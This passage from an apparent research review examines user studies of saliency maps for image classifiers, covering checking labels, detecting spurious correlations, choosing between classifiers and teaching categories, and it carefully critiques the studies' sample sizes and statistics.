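Tredowicz and colleagues interpret the 30.0% as a sign that people followed the scorecard where it disagreed with the classifier. That is possible, but someone who had guessed the target and judged by resemblance could have made the same mistakes, since the lookalikes that the scorecard gets wrong may also look most like the target to people. The volunteers also answered "yes" too often overall, on 65% of the photographs when the correct share was 50%.

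The experiment had no heatmap group, so it can't show whether scorecards teach a rule better or worse than heatmaps. The volunteers had no time limit, and the paper doesn't report how long they took. To compare the two, researchers would need to give three groups the same solved examples, one with scorecards, one with heatmaps and one with only the classifier's answers, and record how long each group studied them.

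## What helps users in practical tasks, and how that differs from quick comprehension

Outside experiments, people rarely need to predict a classifier's output, because they can run the classifier. They use saliency maps to catch its mistakes, to decide whether to deploy it, or to learn about the images. A map that is quick to read may not help with any of these tasks.

### What 68 studies found

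*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024; journal version 2025) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, based on a literature search in February 2024. Of these studies, 77.9% measured accuracy, but only ten (14.7%) measured solution time, so the review contains little evidence about speed.

In the 47 studies that compared saliency maps with giving no explanation, Müller found benefits in 55.3%, null effects in 70.2% and negative effects in 29.8%. The percentages total more than 100% because one study can have several outcomes. In the 2022 wolf experiment, for example, Grad-CAM helped people and Saliency made no significant difference, so the experiment fits under both benefits and null effects.

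The percentages also don't measure the size of an effect, so a gain of 21 points counts the same as a gain of 2. A null effect may mean that maps made no difference, or that the researchers tested too few people to detect one. Müller set no minimum standard of quality, and only 52.9% of the studies included any statistical analysis. The 55% figure therefore shouldn't be read as the chance that a map will help.

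Across tasks, saliency maps helped most consistently when people had to find a bias in a classifier. They also helped people learn a strategy that a classifier used successfully, as in the 2022 leaf task. They did not help people understand why a classifier confused similar categories, such as the two kinds of fox. Müller's explanation is that a map shows where to look, so it helps when knowing the location is enough to solve the problem.

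Part of this pattern rests on fewer independent results than the citations suggest. For learning a classifier's strategy, Müller cites the 2022 experiment and the later test of CRAFT by Fel and colleagues, which reused the 2022 scores for heatmaps and the baseline group. The finding about similar categories rests on the same two papers and the experiment by Shen and Huang, in which people could often guess the lookalikes without knowing anything about the classifier. The evidence on finding biases is broader and includes interviews with professional developers.

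Müller also found that maps rarely helped people classify images, whether the task was easy or hard. Plain maps did worse in 76% of the 25 studies that compared them with extended maps or other kinds of explanation. But many of the researchers were presenting their own new method and may have chosen tasks that suited it.

### Checking a classifier's answers

A person who checks a classifier has to accept its correct answers and reject the wrong ones. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested 320 online participants and 11 machine learning researchers on this task. Each person saw photographs with the classifier's label and confidence, and said whether the label was right.

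One group of online participants saw nothing else. Every other group had one additional aid:

- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the classifier's score
- a map of whatever stands out in the photograph, computed without the classifier
- the three training photographs with the same label that most resembled the picture

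About half of the online participants judged ImageNet pictures, and the others judged dog breeds. The classifier had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third wrongly. The researchers had slightly altered the remaining third to make the classifier fail.

| Aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
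| Map made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference. Given about 30 people in each group and the reported spread of scores, a benefit of more than about 4 points on ImageNet is unlikely, so this null result is more informative than most. Similar photographs were significantly better than Grad-CAM for ImageNet. For dog breeds, both similar photographs and extremal perturbation significantly lowered accuracy compared with confidence only. Similar photographs don't help people who can't tell the breeds apart, such as a Gordon setter and a Bernese mountain dog.

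Saliency maps look more helpful when the photographs are unaltered and each kind is weighted by how often it occurs in practice. Under these conditions on ImageNet, people shown confidence scores reached 84.8% accuracy, and people who also had a heatmap reached roughly 87 to 89%. Accepting every label above a fixed confidence level gave 80.8%.

Some of this gain may come from people being more willing to accept labels. Nguyen and colleagues report that people with explanations accepted more labels, except those whose maps did not depend on the classifier. Suppose a map makes people accept an additional 6% of both the right and the wrong labels, without helping them tell the two apart. If the classifier is right three quarters of the time, their accuracy rises by 3 points. If it is right one third of the time, as in the experiment, their accuracy falls by 2 points.

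This can't explain the gain for maps made without the classifier, since people who saw those maps rejected more labels than the other participants did. Those maps contained no information about the classifier's reasons, so something else must have helped.

On unaltered dog pictures, people shown confidence scores or heatmaps did worse than the fixed confidence rule (76.5% against 81.1% in the comparison the researchers highlight). People shown similar photographs did slightly better than the rule, at 82.9%. A heatmap over a dog's body gives someone who doesn't know dog breeds more to interpret but no additional way to check the label.

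The machine learning researchers judged ImageNet pictures. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used similar photographs 76.7%. These groups are too small to show how much expertise matters, but familiarity with Grad-CAM evidently didn't make it a strong aid.

### Finding faults and choosing between classifiers

The 2022 wolf experiment suggests that maps can help users find a fault they haven't been told about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) were more pessimistic in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers to rely on a planted signal, such as a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. When they added the signal to a new image, the classifier switched its prediction to the category associated with that signal more than 85% of the time.

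In one user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that the classifier might rely on a false signal and did not warn the other group.

Adebayo and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with two other explanation methods and with showing the predictions alone. TCAV measures how much the output depends on concepts named in advance. Influence ranking lists the training images that most affected an output. The table gives median ratings, and an asterisk marks the conditions they report as statistically significant.

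| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influence ranking | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation worked without a warning, because people didn't reject the faulty classifier. Müller counts the same study as evidence that maps help, because people recommended the faulty classifier less. The medians support both readings. Without a warning, people with SmoothGrad gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3, one point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two classifiers the same. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so a company that deploys a classifier unless people clearly reject it would still deploy the faulty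 one.

The measured outcome also differs from the one in 2022. Predicting "wolf" for a husky in snow only takes noticing the snow. To advise against the classifier, a person must also decide that relying on snow is a serious fault. Someone could notice that reliance and still recommend the classifier because it is usually right.

Saliency maps can also raise false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues computed how closely SmoothGrad maps of dog pictures with a tag resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.76 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.73 when it did not. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that the classifier relied on it, even if the classifier ignored it. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed a reliance on background blur.

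*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown false signals. It relies on a computed measure, so its argument is about whether the explanations contain this information, not whether people find it.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested two other tasks that developers face. They recruited 43 people with machine learning experience and excluded one. In the first task, participants compared two classifiers that were meant to detect buses and trains. One had learned from correct labels, and the other from pictures of cars, vans and trucks with the wrong label. Participants studied 32 examples and then answered 15 questions, mostly about which classifier was more likely to be right on a new picture. In the second task, they predicted whether blurring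 part of a picture would change a classifier's output.

Some participants saw maps only with the examples, and some saw them throughout. The researchers used SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and an artificial "oracle" map that they designed to point to the right answer. In the first task, the difference between the two classifiers' oracle maps always indicated which classifier was right.

| Maps | Choosing a classifier | Predicting the effect of blur |
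|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No group differed significantly from the group without maps after correcting for multiple comparisons, but each group had only five to seven people. In the first task, a difference would have had to be about 18 points to be significant after that correction, even if we treat every answer as independent. A gain as large as Grad-CAM's on the wolves would only just have passed.

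Among people shown SmoothGrad maps, those who saw them only with the examples scored 31 points higher than those who saw them throughout. Participants' comments suggest that seeing a map with each new picture may have distracted people from a better strategy. Of those who had maps only with the examples, 38.9% mentioned matching new pictures to similar examples, compared with 5.6% of those who always had maps. Most of the rest of that second group described interpreting each map in turn. However, the two SmoothGrad groups had only five and six people, too few to establish this explanation.

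Im and colleagues write that explanations helped people describe the classifiers more accurately. Their figures support this only for the oracle map in the first task, where 5 of 12 people with that map mentioned that one classifier mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with 1 of 6 without maps and 3 of 24 with real maps. In the blurring task, the simplest pattern was that a "no bus or train" output never changed. Five of the 6 people without maps mentioned it, but only 3 of the 24 with real maps did. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people.

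### Teaching people categories

Maps have done better as teaching material. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) taught online workers to recognise five species of butterfly, three conditions of the retina, or three handwritten Chinese characters. Learners named the category of each of 20 teaching images, then saw the correct label. For some learners, the image also alternated every half second with a map from a forerunner of Grad-CAM. All learners then classified 20 new images without feedback or maps.

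In teaching, learners were supposed to learn the true categories, whereas in the 2022 experiment they were supposed to learn the classifier's rule. A faithful map therefore helps in teaching only if the classifier's rule is worth learning; the wolf classifier's maps, for example, would teach people to look for snow.

Mac Aodha and colleagues chose the teaching images either at random or with one of two programs. STRICT, the existing program, did not take explanations into account. EXPLAIN, their own program, gave priority to typical images with clear maps. The table shows test accuracy, with about 40 people per group.

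| Teaching method | Butterflies | Retinas | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% | 33% | 33% |
| Random images, labels only | 65.2% | 51.1% | 47.1% |
| Random images, labels and maps | 67.3% | 62.6% | 58.9% |
| STRICT, labels only | 65.0% | 64.6% | 51.9% |
| EXPLAIN, labels and maps | 68.3% | 72.4% | 46.4% |

Comparing the two rows with random images isolates the effect of the maps, which added 2 points for butterflies and about 12 for each of the other sets. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, each difference would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. The two larger gains are therefore probably real, but the gain for butterflies could be due to chance.

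Mac Aodha and colleagues' learning curves for the Chinese characters rise over the 20 images with every teaching method. The curves also show why EXPLAIN did badly on this set. Everyone taught with EXPLAIN saw the same sequence, and the vast majority got the fourth image, an unusual example, wrong. Learners later did worse on that character. When the researchers rebuilt the sequence using people's judgements of similarity and hand-assigned scores for the clarity of the maps, accuracy rose to 65.4%. How fast people learn therefore depends on which examples they see as well as on the maps.

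These results show that maps let people learn more from the same number of images, but not necessarily more per minute, because learners could look at the feedback for as long as they liked after a compulsory two seconds.

### Why quick reading and usefulness can part

People may be more likely to accept a classifier's errors when its map is easy to read. In Nguyen and colleagues' test with the altered dog pictures, people shown heatmaps or similar photographs tended to accept more wrong labels. Biessmann and Refiano reported a similar tendency with their most readable masked faces. Müller also cites an experiment in which well-placed, interpretable maps led people to agree with a classifier whether or not it was right. The evidence that maps can increase agreement is fairly good, but it is less clear that ease of reading is the cause, since readable maps differ from others in more than one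 way.

People may also settle quickly on a wrong rule. In the study by Im and colleagues, one participant with Grad-CAM maps wrote of the bus and train classifier, "It looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern". In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, even participants who predicted accurately often described the wrong rule. According to Müller, developers in one study stopped searching for more faults once a few maps showed an apparent problem. People do form wrong rules from maps, but it is only plausible that they form them faster than right ones. Testing this would require asking people for their current rule after every example.

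Studying saliency maps for longer could plausibly help people later, but this has not been shown. In the teaching experiment, the benefit lasted after the maps were removed, but the experiment does not show that longer study produced it. Students with structured attention graphs took longer and answered better, but they could still see the graphs while answering. An experiment could test this by assigning people to study the same maps for a short or long time, then testing them without the maps a day later.

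People can feel they understand a model better than they do when tested. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people explanations of two simple kinds of model. Participants judged one statement that the explanation supported and one that went beyond it. They understood lists of important features and pictures of decision boundaries best, but also drew unsupported conclusions from these most often. People who drew such conclusions were more confident than people who recognised the explanation's limits.

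A heatmap is much like a list of important features, though Xuan and colleagues did not test image heatmaps. A viewer who sees snow highlighted in one photograph might similarly conclude that snow always produces "wolf", which a single map can't show. Baer and colleagues tested heatmaps over curves and found that, in groups that performed close to guessing, more than a third of people still felt they understood.

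A newer experiment shows how easily the feeling of understanding alone can change. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven explanatory displays, including a heatmap over a circuit board. Each person saw every display both with and without an explanation written by a language model. The text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01.

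Truss and colleagues measured perceived understanding and did not test whether people could predict anything. The text for the circuit board explained what the colours meant and said that the heatmap did not show why the model had flagged that spot. A reader could learn from this how to read the display and still not know how the model works. The text also said that such heatmaps had improved inspectors' accuracy, and that statement alone could raise trust.

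### When seconds matter

Speed still matters to someone who is busy or has many images to inspect. Suppose a checker needs 10 seconds per image without a map and notices 60% of a classifier's errors. With a map, the checker needs 13 seconds and notices 75%. If 5% of the outputs are wrong, in an hour the checker finds 10.8 errors among 360 images without the map and 10.4 among 277 images with it. The map therefore helps the checker catch a larger share of the errors, but not more errors per hour. If the checker must inspect all 360 images anyway, using the map takes 18 more minutes and catches 2.7 more errors, which may be worth the time in a hospital but not in a photo archive.

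Busy people may also skip an explanation that takes a long time to read, and then its quality makes no difference. This is plausible, but testing it would require giving people a realistic workload and a deadline and letting them decide whether to open the explanation.

Saliency maps have the best chance of saving time when the user needs to find something. Müller cites older research on visual inspection in which correct highlights consistently helped people find targets. Truss and colleagues cite factory experiments in which saliency maps improved the detection of defects. According to text their language model wrote about those experiments, inspectors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on sound and faulty products) rose from 88.6% to 96.3%, with no loss of speed. These figures are second-hand, but the result makes sense for this task because an inspector who sees a highlighted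 connector can examine it and decide without learning anything about the classifier's rule.
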